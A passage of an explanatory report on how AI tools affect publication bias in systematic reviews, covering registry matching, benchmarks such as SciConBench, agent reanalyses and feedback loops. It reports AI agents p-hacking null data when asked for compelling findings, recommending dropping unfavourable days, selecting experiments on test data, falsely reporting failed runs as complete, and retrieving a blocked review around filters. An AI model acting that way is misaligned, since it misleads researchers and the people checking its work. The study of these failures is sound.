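To find out which registered trials never led to a paper, a tool has to match registry records to articles. The obvious link is the trial's registration number, but authors often leave it out. Among 750 trials with journal articles in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the registry linked to the article for 58%, and only 37% of the abstracts gave the number. In *Determinants of publication likelihood and timeliness for clinical studies*, a check of cardiovascular trials suggested that about 19% of those that looked unpublished probably had a paper.

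When an article's index entry lacks the trial's registration number, a tool can use other clues, such as the title and abstract. *Linking Trials to Publications* reports that its matching tool identified only a third to a half of such papers with high confidence this way. The developers have since extended the search to full texts. When a match fails, a summary may count the same trial twice, once from the journal and once from the registry. This gives published results extra weight and cancels some of the benefit of finding the missing ones.

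Posted results can also depart from the registered plan, but language models are good at detecting this when given both. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* found that they detected 97% of outcome changes, at a cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial.

A registry can help even when it contains no results, because it shows how many trials are missing. In the running example, suppose a reviewer knows that 100 teams registered a study and assumes that all 66 missing results were non-significant. The reviewer could then give the 17 published non-significant studies the weight of 83. If those 17 are typical, the corrected average is the true effect, 0.20, and the reviewer doesn't have to guess the publication rate. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) cites two methods that use registry data in corrections. But assuming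 that every missing result is non-significant can be badly wrong. It would have made the estimate too low for the economics trials that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues traced.

### Regulators' files, theses and preprints

The FDA's files are the best source of unpublished results for the medicines they cover, as the antidepressant comparison showed. They are long documents written for regulators, and extracting results from them would be a good use of a language model. But AutoSynthesis searches preprint servers and indexes of papers, and AutoAnalysis is limited to peer-reviewed work, so neither would find these files. Xing and colleagues suggest training models on FDA data to recognize publication bias. That might work for drug trials, but the patterns may not carry over to fields where studies go unpublished for different reasons.

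Preprints are easier to search, but they may not help as much. AutoSynthesis found one study on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, that the human review's sources had not covered. One of the system's 20 results came from a working paper. Including it raised the average slightly, from 0.133 for the 19 published results to 0.143 for all 20.

A single result is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect few null results in preprints, since most of the null studies that Franco and colleagues traced were never written up. Theses may be a better source because students usually have to write up whatever they find. Reviews that exclude theses, as AutoAnalysis does, may miss these null results.

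### Re-running published analyses

When researchers share their data, an AI agent can repeat the analysis instead of relying on the reported number. This could remove some of the inflation caused by p-hacking, because the agent doesn't have to choose the version of the analysis that happened to give a significant result.

Holtdirk and colleagues tried this with 180 social science studies. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 each paper, a dataset and one claim to test, and told it to choose a reasonable analysis without copying the reported statistics. It ran each test five times and produced usable estimates for 169 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of them, but its average effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24% and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 came within 0.05 in 34% of studies.

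Some of the mismatches have causes other than model error. For some studies, the original data were unavailable, so the researchers used data from a later replication, where effects are often smaller. Human reanalyses also differ from the original results. In the 82 studies that people had reanalyzed, their results were within 0.05 of the original effect 28% of the time and led to the same conclusion 83% of the time, compared with 40% and 95% for Claude.

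Claude's closer agreement with the published results may be a weakness if the purpose is to correct the literature. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses, which suggests that it may have stayed too close to the published results. There is some evidence against this. Its match rate hardly changed when it received only the abstract, and differed by only 4 percentage points between a prompt that expected the claim to hold and one that doubted it. Holtdirk and colleagues also found no sign that Claude was recalling the results from training. The human analysts were free to choose their own approach, which may explain why they departed further from the original.

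The match rates don't show whether the new estimates were smaller on average, which is what matters for publication bias. Reanalysis also needs data. The researchers had to drop 57 of 251 suitable studies because no data were available and another four because the data were private, even though the sample came from a project that had set out to collect such data.

### Results that nobody recorded

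Some results can't be found by searching. Seven of the 29 trials in the network meta-analysis were missing from the US registry, although they had been published. An unpublished trial from the same period might have left no public record. Most fields outside medicine have no comparable registry, so a null result that nobody wrote up may exist only in a researcher's files. A person can sometimes get it by asking, as Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues did. In other cases no result exists, because the study collapsed before anyone collected the data.

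When checking a study for p-hacking, an agent with the raw data can run the analyses that the researchers might have tried, but it can't tell which ones they did try. It also can't restore any outcomes or groups of participants that they deleted before sharing the file.

AI agents could make this gap smaller in future research, because software can save every step they take. AutoSynthesis already records its decisions and intermediate results. If researchers published a similar log whenever they used an agent to analyse data, readers could see all 55 models from a run instead of the one in the paper. The log would still exclude anything the researchers tried outside the agent, and any run they chose not to share.

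## How complete AI reviews compare with expert reviews

When an AI tool carries out a whole review, errors could accumulate from stage to stage, or later steps could correct earlier ones. Researchers have begun to test this by comparing finished AI reviews with expert reviews of the same questions. The AI reviews contain a lot of correct information, but they often leave out important findings or state weak ones too firmly. None of these tests measures publication bias, and some could give a tool a higher score for repeating it.

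### How SciConBench scores a conclusion

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test, SciConBench, which is built from Cochrane's systematic reviews. By October 2026 it contained 9,214 questions. Each question comes from a review's stated objective, and the reference answer is the review's own conclusion. An AI system has to find and weigh evidence, then write a one-paragraph conclusion.

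A language model then splits both conclusions into single facts, so that "the drug reduces pain but may cause nausea" becomes two. Another model checks the AI system's facts against the Cochrane review:

precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)

Recall here is the share of the reviewers' facts that the AI system's conclusion also contains. The final score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

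For example, if the review supports 60% of a system's facts and contradicts 5%, precision is 0.57. If the system also covers 40% of the reviewers' facts, its F1 score is 0.47.

A system could score well by finding and copying the Cochrane review, so the researchers filtered out Cochrane's websites, search results whose titles contained "Cochrane" or the review's title, and papers published after the review. The main test used 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended.

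OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest of eight systems when the expert review was blocked, at 0.337 out of 1. The others included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. In a September 2026 update, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and six other new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The update used a different selection of 185 reviews, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

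### What a low score means

The Cochrane reviews supported 45% of the facts in o3-deep-research's answers, contradicted 6% and neither supported nor contradicted the other 49%, so a score of 0.337 does not mean that two-thirds of an answer is wrong. Some of that 49% may be true, because the checking model had only each review's abstract and plain-language summary. Long answers lose the most points for these unconfirmed facts. GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per answer, compared with about 11 in the reviewers' conclusions.

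The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95 when entered as answers, but this shows only that a near-perfect match gets a high score. No independent experts attempted the task. Another team of experts might emphasize different facts and score well below 0.95 without making any mistakes.

Length also affects the share of AI conclusions with at least one fact contradicting the Cochrane review, which ranged from 45% to 84% in the study. Only about 4% to 8% of individual facts contradicted the review. GPT-5.1 had the 84% rate, in a run with the review available, and wrote about 54 facts per answer. DR Tulu, a small open research model, had the 45% rate and wrote about 16 facts per answer, although a slightly larger share of its facts were contradictory. The labels are also uncertain, since two doctors who checked a sample agreed on only 69% of them.

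### When the answer is already online

The table shows F1 scores for five of the systems. The two deep research systems always search, so they have no score from memory.

| System | From memory | With search | With search, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | | 0.427 | 0.315 |
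| o3-deep-research | | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Blocking the review lowered the score of every system that searched, by 0.02 to 0.17. Without it, none of the three general models did clearly better than it had from memory, which suggests that much of the benefit of searching came from finding the answer. The researchers told the systems not to use Cochrane reviews, but for most of them the filters still caught between half and four-fifths of their Google searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the researchers tested later, retrieved one blocked review from another database using a DOI it had memorized, a loophole they then closed.

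Some of the drop may instead have happened because the filters also blocked any web page containing the word "Cochrane", which could include reviews by other teams that used Cochrane's methods. In a manual check, about 7% of the material the filters removed was harmless.

Finding a good existing review is a sensible way to answer a question, so the blocked scores understate how well these tools do when one exists. The scores are a better guide to how the tools do on questions that nobody has reviewed yet. On those questions, a tool may also miss unpublished trials, which Cochrane's reviewers often search for. For one review in the benchmark, on therapy for insomnia in people with cancer, the reviewers searched trial registries as well as journals. The AI systems could search Google, open web pages and search open-access papers, but they had no dedicated registry search. They were also instructed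 to prefer peer-reviewed papers, which steers them away from sources of unpublished results.

### Whether the errors favour treatments

If AI conclusions exaggerated benefits more often than they understated them, that would suggest these tools amplify publication bias. Jung and colleagues give examples of both errors in their failure analysis but don't count them.

In one example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence showed the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review had called the effect on major outcomes such as heart attacks inconclusive, with low or very low certainty. In another, o3-deep-research wrote that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain brought no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The review had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Both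 statements about surgery could be true, because the model wrote about open surgery and the review's conclusion covers clot removal in general.

The researchers also read 20 logs of how systems reached their answers, and in 18 of them the system made errors when combining the evidence. Systems repeatedly turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. They also repeatedly reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. The first error makes treatments look more effective, and it fits Polzak and colleagues' finding that models struggle most when reviewers call an effect uncertain. But 20 logs are too few to show how common this error is.

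A larger count would be fairly easy to do. GPT-5.1 alone produced about 640 facts that contradicted a Cochrane review when that review was blocked. Doctors could sort these facts by whether they made a treatment look better than the review did, worse, or neither. If a large majority made the treatment look better, that would be good evidence of a tilt towards benefit, at least for that model.

Every system except DR Tulu scored lower on treatment reviews, where such a tilt would matter most, than on the rest. Treatment reviews made up 238 of the 268 reviews.

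### Consumer tools

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to three tools that people use for health questions, without blocking anything. Google's AI Mode scored 0.361, its AI Overview scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, scored 0.522. At least half of each tool's answers contained a fact that contradicted the Cochrane review, although only 3% of OpenEvidence's individual facts did so.

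The researchers blame poor synthesis rather than missing information, because the reviews were available online. They may be right, but the tools may not have found those reviews. For the audit, the researchers also asked formal questions that named the patients and treatments, and requested a full paragraph on the strengths and limits of the evidence. Ordinary users ask vaguer questions and may get different answers.

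### A test against a 102-article review

Newer models still overstated agreement even when they had every relevant article. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) chose a topic whose literature they knew completely, the Spanish plume, which is a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review led by Schultz had identified 102 articles that mention it. They ran the tools in July and August 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of Gemini.

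In the first search for the articles, the best of five tools found 42 and the worst found 7. Much of the shortfall was due to limited access. When the researchers signed in to a university library, the coding agent Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code went from 15 to 79. Signing in also got the agents past websites that had blocked them as bots, so the gain doesn't come only from subscriptions.

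Three tools then received all 102 articles and classified how each one used the term. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. But they also classified 40% (Claude Code) to 79% (Codex) of the 84 articles that only mention it in passing as substantial discussion. In a review of a treatment, the same mistake could make a claim look well supported because many papers repeat it, even if few of them tested it.

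Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis, and two experts scored it without knowing which tool had written it. One synthesis claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt prohibited claiming a consensus unless the sources showed one. Both experts questioned the confident language in the section on areas of agreement. One synthesis also inherited an error from the literature. It described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, although the original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer.

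The experts found the syntheses mostly accurate but lacking in insight. They disagreed about which was best and gave identical scores only 24% of the time. One of them had led the original review and may have preferred answers that resembled it. The prompt penalized unsupported claims without asking for interpretation, which probably encouraged cautious summaries. Each tool ran only once, on a topic with no treatment effect to inflate, so the test provides little evidence of how often the tools would inflate treatment effects in medicine.

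### Screening and extraction in epidemiology

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes *AgentSLR*, a system and benchmark for reviews of dangerous infectious diseases, including Ebola and Zika. The paper compares the decisions of five models with those of expert reviewers on 16,248 articles. The models, from 2025 and early 2026, were GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

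The screening method affected how many relevant articles were kept. When gpt-oss-120b screened abstracts and then full texts, it kept 81% of the relevant articles. It kept 89% when it skipped the abstracts, and 92% when people screened the abstracts first. Skipping the abstracts could be especially useful for finding null results, because authors sometimes report them only in the full text. The benchmark didn't measure whether the articles lost at the abstract stage had different results from the rest.

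Extracting data was harder. No model's average F1 score for the contents of extracted records exceeded 0.67, and none reached 0.60 for disease measures such as the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Six epidemiologists who checked the output of gpt-oss-120b found that it sometimes failed to distinguish a paper's new findings from earlier findings the paper cited. A tool that records both as new counts the earlier study twice. In a review of treatments, this could add to publication bias, because significant results are cited more often.

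The benchmark does not score the final written review or any meta-analysis. Its main outcomes also have no obvious null result, so publication bias may affect them differently than it affects treatment effects.

### Where automated reviews do best

The clearest success of complete AI reviews is their speed. The *AgentSLR* workflow took about 20 hours per disease, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work. Epidemiologists considered its disease measures close to usable under moderate supervision and said the output gave them a starting point they could correct. The workflow cost about $14 per disease with gpt-oss-120b and $1,348 with GPT-5.2, although the two models had almost the same average score.

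Newer tools are also good at copying text accurately. In the Spanish plume test, all 201 quotations that Codex and Claude Code entered in their databases matched the cited articles word for word, but NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. In its synthesis, NotebookLM also attributed a referee's sentence about a manuscript to the published article.

Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on 244 documents about AI and work. GPT-5 identified 91.8% of the relevant documents, and the models extracted titles and sources with over 90% accuracy. Performance fell most when the models had to interpret and combine documents.

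Other teams have built systems that automate most of a review, including one by Cao and colleagues for Cochrane-style clinical reviews. According to the *AgentSLR* paper, such systems tend to be tailored to a single field. A tool that reproduced expert reviews in that field could save a great deal of work, but its estimates could still be affected by publication bias.

### When the expert review is biased too

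All these tests treat an expert review as the correct answer. In the running example, the expert review's pooled estimate is 0.32 but the true effect is 0.20, so a tool that recovered the missing studies and reported 0.20 would be marked wrong.

The problem is probably smaller for Cochrane reviews than for most others. Besides searching registries, Cochrane's reviewers rate the certainty of their evidence and can lower the rating if they suspect publication bias. Their conclusions may therefore be cautious even when their pooled estimates are too high. But they can't include trials they can find no record of, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews may contain biases of their own.

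Experts also make ordinary mistakes. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) compared data that models extracted from 536 papers with data from a human review. GPT-4.1 was about 78% accurate and GPT-5 about 82%. The researchers suggest that when the models agree with each other but not with the human data, the human data may be wrong. These disagreements are useful for choosing which entries to recheck, but they don't prove that the human data is wrong, because different models can make the same error.

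### A test that would measure the bias ratio

A test of publication bias needs an answer that doesn't depend on the published literature. The best questions would be ones that a large preregistered study is about to settle, or that a regulator's complete trial data will settle once public. Each tool would give an effect size and an interval before the results came out, so it couldn't find the answer online or have learned it in training. Either would be a serious risk with a famous case such as the older antidepressants.

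On the same date, a statistician would pool the published studies by a method chosen in advance, giving the published average used to calculate the bias ratio. For the older antidepressants, a tool with an estimate of 0.36, halfway between the FDA's figure and the journals', would have a ratio of 0.5.

Each tool should answer every question using only published papers, to show what it does with a biased literature. It should then answer again with access to registries and regulators' files, to show how much of the missing evidence it can recover. A team of human reviewers should answer the same questions, because they may not have a ratio of 1 either.

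The ratio for a single question would be unreliable if the published average were nearly right. A better summary would divide the tool's total error across all the questions by the total error of the published averages. The number of questions needed depends on how much the tool's answers vary. Suppose the published averages are too high by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and the gap between the tool's estimate and the published average typically varies by 0.10 standard deviations from question to question. About 30 questions would then usually be enough to distinguish a ratio of 1.5 from 1, and about 200 would be needed to distinguish 1.2 from 1.

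Finding 200 suitable questions would be difficult, and they wouldn't represent all of science. Researchers tend to run large replications of findings they already doubt, and complete regulatory data exist mainly for medicines. Lewis and colleagues also point out that a replication may study different people from the original experiments. But even 30 questions would provide more direct evidence about publication bias than checking whether AI reviews agree with thousands of expert reviews.

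### Are evaluations of these tools selectively reported?

Like other scientists, researchers who test AI tools can be tempted to try several prompts and report only the best one, or to abandon a study in which the tool does badly. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examines 440 separate tests from 229 studies that had appeared by December 2025.

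Those studies claimed that AI outperformed a comparator in 64.8% of the tests and was ready for practical use in 47.5%. Most claims were cautiously worded, and nearly all those about readiness were qualified. Such wording is not much like the spin in clinical trial abstracts.

The lack of safeguards is more worrying. Researchers should choose their test questions before they start adjusting prompts, and shouldn't use those questions to make the adjustments. Only one of the 440 tests reported doing this. Reporting of study protocols averaged 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers usually can't check whether researchers changed their methods or outcomes during the study. Some researchers may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

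An earlier review, *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025), assessed 19 studies of models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and found direct signs of the problem. Many of the evaluators already knew the correct answers or adjusted their prompts during testing to improve the results. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 100 papers, and the tool is right 80% of the time with each prompt. If the errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 86% by chance. In practice, the gain would be smaller because different prompts tend to fail on the same papers, but the reported score would still be too high.

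It is harder to tell whether whole studies are missing. Clark and colleagues couldn't test for publication bias because they had fewer than ten studies of each task. Unfavourable results do get published, though. Lieberum and colleagues, cited by Al Kalbani and colleagues, reviewed 37 studies whose authors judged AI promising in 54%, were neutral in 24% and judged it not promising in 22%. Clark and colleagues also found that the tools typically missed 91% of the relevant studies when searching.

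Companies and teams that build review tools benefit from showing that their tools work, while teams that build benchmarks benefit if current models do badly, because a test that every model passes attracts little interest. Selective reporting could therefore make AI tools look too good in papers by tool builders and too weak in benchmark papers, and averaging the two sets of results wouldn't necessarily give an accurate estimate.

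The best check would be a complete list of the studies that researchers started, like the one that revealed the missing antidepressant trials. No such list exists for evaluations of AI tools. If researchers registered the model, prompts and main outcome of each evaluation before running it, others could later count how many evaluations were never published and find out how those had turned out.

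## How biases compound when AI output returns to the literature

Researchers now use AI to analyse data, write papers and review them. Later models may search those papers or train on them, so a small bias in one summary could grow over several rounds. *Dead Science Walking* tries to calculate how much an AI system adds to publication bias. Part of its argument is sound, although the resulting number is not reliable.

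### The null result gap

The paper is about AI scientist systems, which propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. It starts from a quantity it calls the null result gap:

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true

For psychology, the paper assumes that the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful and that 36% are true, because about 36 of 100 studies replicated in a large 2015 project. The gap is therefore 0.56. The paper roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

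Three stages of an AI system then multiply the bias. The paper assigns a factor of 1.4 to search, 1.3 to writing and 1.2 to automated evaluation, in which a model decides which ideas to keep:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

It concludes that a standard system can more than double the distortion in its sources. It describes the factors as first-order estimates but argues that their exact values don't matter, since even a factor of 1.1 at every stage compounds to 1.33.

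### Problems with the calculation

Nobody measured these factors in an AI system. The 1.4 for search rests partly on Franco and colleagues' survey experiments, where strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. But that difference creates the original gap, so using it again for search counts it twice. The 1.3 for writing comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's work on overgeneralization, which can affect null findings too. The 1.2 for evaluation comes from tests in which models preferred longer answers or whichever answer came first, and neither bias necessarily favours positive results.

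The paper also calculates its amplification index inconsistently. It defines the index as the product of the three factors, but for psychology it also multiplies by the gap, giving 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. It interprets a value above 1 as a sign of saturation. But if 36% of hypotheses are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even if papers present every hypothesis as successful. The gap can therefore grow by at most 14%, while even the mildest setting in the paper implies growth of 33%.

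The 36% is also doubtful, because a failed replication doesn't prove a hypothesis false. In the running example of 100 studies, the treatment works, yet about 83 of 100 replications with the same sample size would miss significance. Counting each miss as a false hypothesis would put the share of true hypotheses at 17% when it is really 100%.

Finally, the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the model cannot represent a stage that reduces bias, such as a system that searches trial registries and recovers missing null results.

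The idea that small biases compound still holds. If each factor is how much more weight a stage gives to a significant paper than to a null one, the factors multiply. The table shows the result for the 34 published studies in the example, where the true effect is 0.20.

| Factors for search, writing and evaluation | Combined preference | Average effect | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
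| 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.33 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 1.2, 1.15, 1.1 | 1.52 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 1.5 |

Three 10% preferences, each hard to notice on its own, would together raise the error by about a fifth. The paper's main setting would raise it by about half.

### When the bias grows from round to round

A loop adds another step, because the output of one round becomes part of the literature for the next. Let s be the share of the literature that new AI-written papers make up after a round, and k the error in those papers divided by the error in the literature they drew on. Then:

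next error = current error × (1 + s × (k − 1))

If s is 10% and k is 1.5, the error grows by 5% per round and by 63% after ten rounds. In the example, the published average would rise from 0.32 to 0.40. The average would eventually stop rising, because even the significant studies average only 0.50. If k is 1, the error stays the same. If the AI-written papers report new data honestly, k is 0 and the error shrinks by 10% each round.

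Repetition can mislead readers even when k is 1. Suppose 34 AI-written papers restate the original findings and a later tool counts them as new studies. The average is still 0.32, but the 95% confidence interval narrows from 0.25–0.39 to 0.27–0.37. *Dead Science Walking* calls this ghost evidence. It cites a report by GPTZero, an AI-detection company, of 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The paper takes this as a sign that unchecked AI text already reaches the record, though invented citations are a different problem from inflated effects.

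Whether the loop amplifies publication bias therefore depends largely on k, and the best evidence on that comes from watching AI agents analyse data.

### Agents that choose favourable analyses

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. The main experiment simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up time and the group of participants to analyse. They prompted the agent to produce a "compelling, defensible finding" and to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

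A test planned in advance would be significant in about 5% of datasets with no real effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. Luna's rate was almost the same on data from three real economics studies, where the researchers had shuffled or invented the treatment so that it could have no effect.

An agent can get a significant result without falsifying anything. With 18 independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one will be significant about 60% of the time, and splitting the sample by age or site adds chances. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data, so the adjustment didn't work.

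The prompt probably explains much of this, since it asks for a compelling finding and "we found nothing" is a poor answer. An agent given one fixed analysis would have no such choice. Agents also differ, and on data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis when the researchers reran it on different parts of the data.

Bias can also enter after the analysis, when an agent turns its estimates into a conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, an earlier version of the study of Claude Code and Codex described above, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also explicitly told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. An AI research assistant that read only the conclusions would therefore get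 the wrong answer, while a meta-analyst who extracted the estimates would see little difference.

Some users ask AI for favourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff test product changes on live users. One user asked for any seven-day period with a significant result. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with unfavourable readings. The team now audits completed sessions for this. These were business experiments, but academics have similar reasons to want a positive result.

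Fully automated research systems can select results without being told to. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both chose which experiments to report partly by how the experiments scored on the test data, which researchers are supposed to save for a final check. The team found no sign that either system had trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering measures of performance.

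These experiments make it plausible that k is above 1 for papers that come from open-ended requests. They don't establish its value, because human researchers also p-hack and nobody gave them the same datasets and prompt for comparison.

### Mass-produced and fabricated papers

Public datasets make this kind of selection easy to repeat. A health survey that records 50 habits and 20 diseases offers 1,000 pairs to test. If no habit is related to any disease, about 50 pairs will be significant by chance at the 5% level, and an agent could write a paper on each. Every paper could report its numbers correctly, but the other 950 results would go unreported. Because each paper would cover a different pair, a meta-analyst would have no group of similar studies to check for signs of bias.

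Submissions are rising. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, cite an increase of about 42% at the journal *Organization Science* after ChatGPT's release. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*. Neither figure shows how many of the extra papers AI produced, or how many are bad.

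Fabricated studies are a more direct threat to reviews. A forger can choose any sample size, and a meta-analysis gives large studies more weight. Adding one invented trial with an effect of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.05 to the 34 published studies would raise the pooled estimate from 0.32 to 0.38.

In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, Reynolds and colleagues warn that AI could flood the literature with convincing fakes. According to the University of Cambridge, where they work, systematic reviews already unknowingly cite retracted papers, and most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after their authors learn of the problem. Bad studies are therefore slow to be removed from reviews, but these findings don't show how many of them AI wrote, since researchers were fabricating data long before language models existed.

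AI tools have been no better at noticing when papers have been retracted. *Dead Science Walking* cites a test in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problem. In another test, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. These models are old, and a tool that looks up each paper's status could avoid the error, but it would still miss fake papers that haven't been retracted.

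AI-written papers can contain invented material even when nobody intends fraud. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. In another study it cites, coding agents ended 641 of 849 failed runs by reporting that the work was complete. A failed run isn't a null result, but a researcher who trusts such a report may publish a result that was never obtained.

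### AI peer reviewers and null results

Peer review could keep weak papers out of the literature that AI summarizes, but AI now writes many of the reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

AI reviewers tend to score papers higher than people do. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had nine open models score full papers, mostly in computer science. The models' averages ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while typical human scores were between 3 and 7. The gap was largest on the papers people had rated lowest and small on those they had rated highest. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern, so the small gap on the best papers doesn't show that the models could recognize strong work.

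An AI reviewer would add to publication bias if it ranked papers with positive results higher when space is limited. Leniency alone would not have this effect, because a reviewer that accepts everything also accepts null results. In the simulations of *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers 9 to 24 percentage points more often than matched human-written ones. If AI-written papers report more positive results, this preference would indirectly favour positive results.

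There is similar evidence for research ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated AI-generated hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own 4.36. The AI-generated set included fewer null hypotheses, so a system that chose its experiments using such ratings might test even fewer. But the two sets also differed in many other ways, and Gemini was rating novelty, not deciding what to publish.

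None of these figures separates null results from other results. Giving AI reviewers the paired study descriptions that Chopra and colleagues showed to economists would directly test whether the models penalize null results as the economists did. This test would cost very little.

Reviewers also have to spot errors, which they may not be able to do from a paper's text alone. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal set up by AI agents, where referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions.

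### What model collapse does and doesn't imply

AI output can also return as training data for later models. *Dead Science Walking* compares this to model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. In model collapse, models trained on text from earlier models can permanently lose rare kinds of content.

Suppose 5% of texts report a null result, and each new model learns only from 50 texts written by the previous one. There is an 8% chance that those 50 include no null results, which leaves the new model and its successors with none to learn from. Otherwise, the share of null results can rise or fall by chance with each generation. Overall, in this simple setting, the share eventually reaches zero 95% of the time.

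Published research is unlikely to follow this path. Models train on so many texts that null results won't vanish by chance during sampling, old papers stay available, and people keep writing new ones. But AI-written papers may dilute null results, much as generated papers crowded out real ones in Alemohammad and colleagues' twelve-round citation experiment.

Collapse also explains a loss of variety better than it explains inflated effects. Random loss at both extremes would remove unusually large estimates as well as unusually small ones, so the average would stay about the same. The average would rise only if something favoured positive results, such as an agent that searches for significance or a reviewer that prefers it.

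### The case that AI makes failures worth publishing

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that AI could reverse the incentive to leave failed experiments unpublished. Leaving them unpublished made sense when finding a relevant failure took longer than repeating the experiment. A model can search thousands of records in minutes, so a published failure now has a good chance of helping someone. The paper cites work by Toniato and colleagues (2025), who improved a model's predictions of chemical reactions by including failed reactions in its training. It proposes labeling failures by type, because a botched experiment provides little evidence about whether the hypothesis was true.

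Making papers easier to write could also reduce the bias. Researchers already write up most of their significant results, so the additional papers should mainly report null ones. If the share of null studies in print rose from one in five to one in two in the running example, the published average would fall from 0.32 to 0.24, removing almost two-thirds of the error.

But time is only one obstacle. Franco and colleagues found that researchers often leave null studies unwritten because they expect journals to reject them, and faster drafting doesn't change that expectation. The paper itself concedes that the pressure on researchers will remain unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for failures.

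So far, the published record shows no sign of a surge in null results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for statements of no effect, no difference or no relationship. From 2010 to 2025, an average of 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no such statement. That share had been falling, which would fit with reforms such as preregistration, but it rose sharply in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

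This is evidence against the optimistic prediction, but weak evidence that AI caused the rise. Many papers published in 2023 reported studies designed before ChatGPT existed. The researchers couldn't tell which authors used AI, and an abstract may omit a null result that appears in the full paper. AI polishing alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. When the researchers had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts without changing their content, the proportion of null statements stayed the same.

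### Automated checks on weak findings

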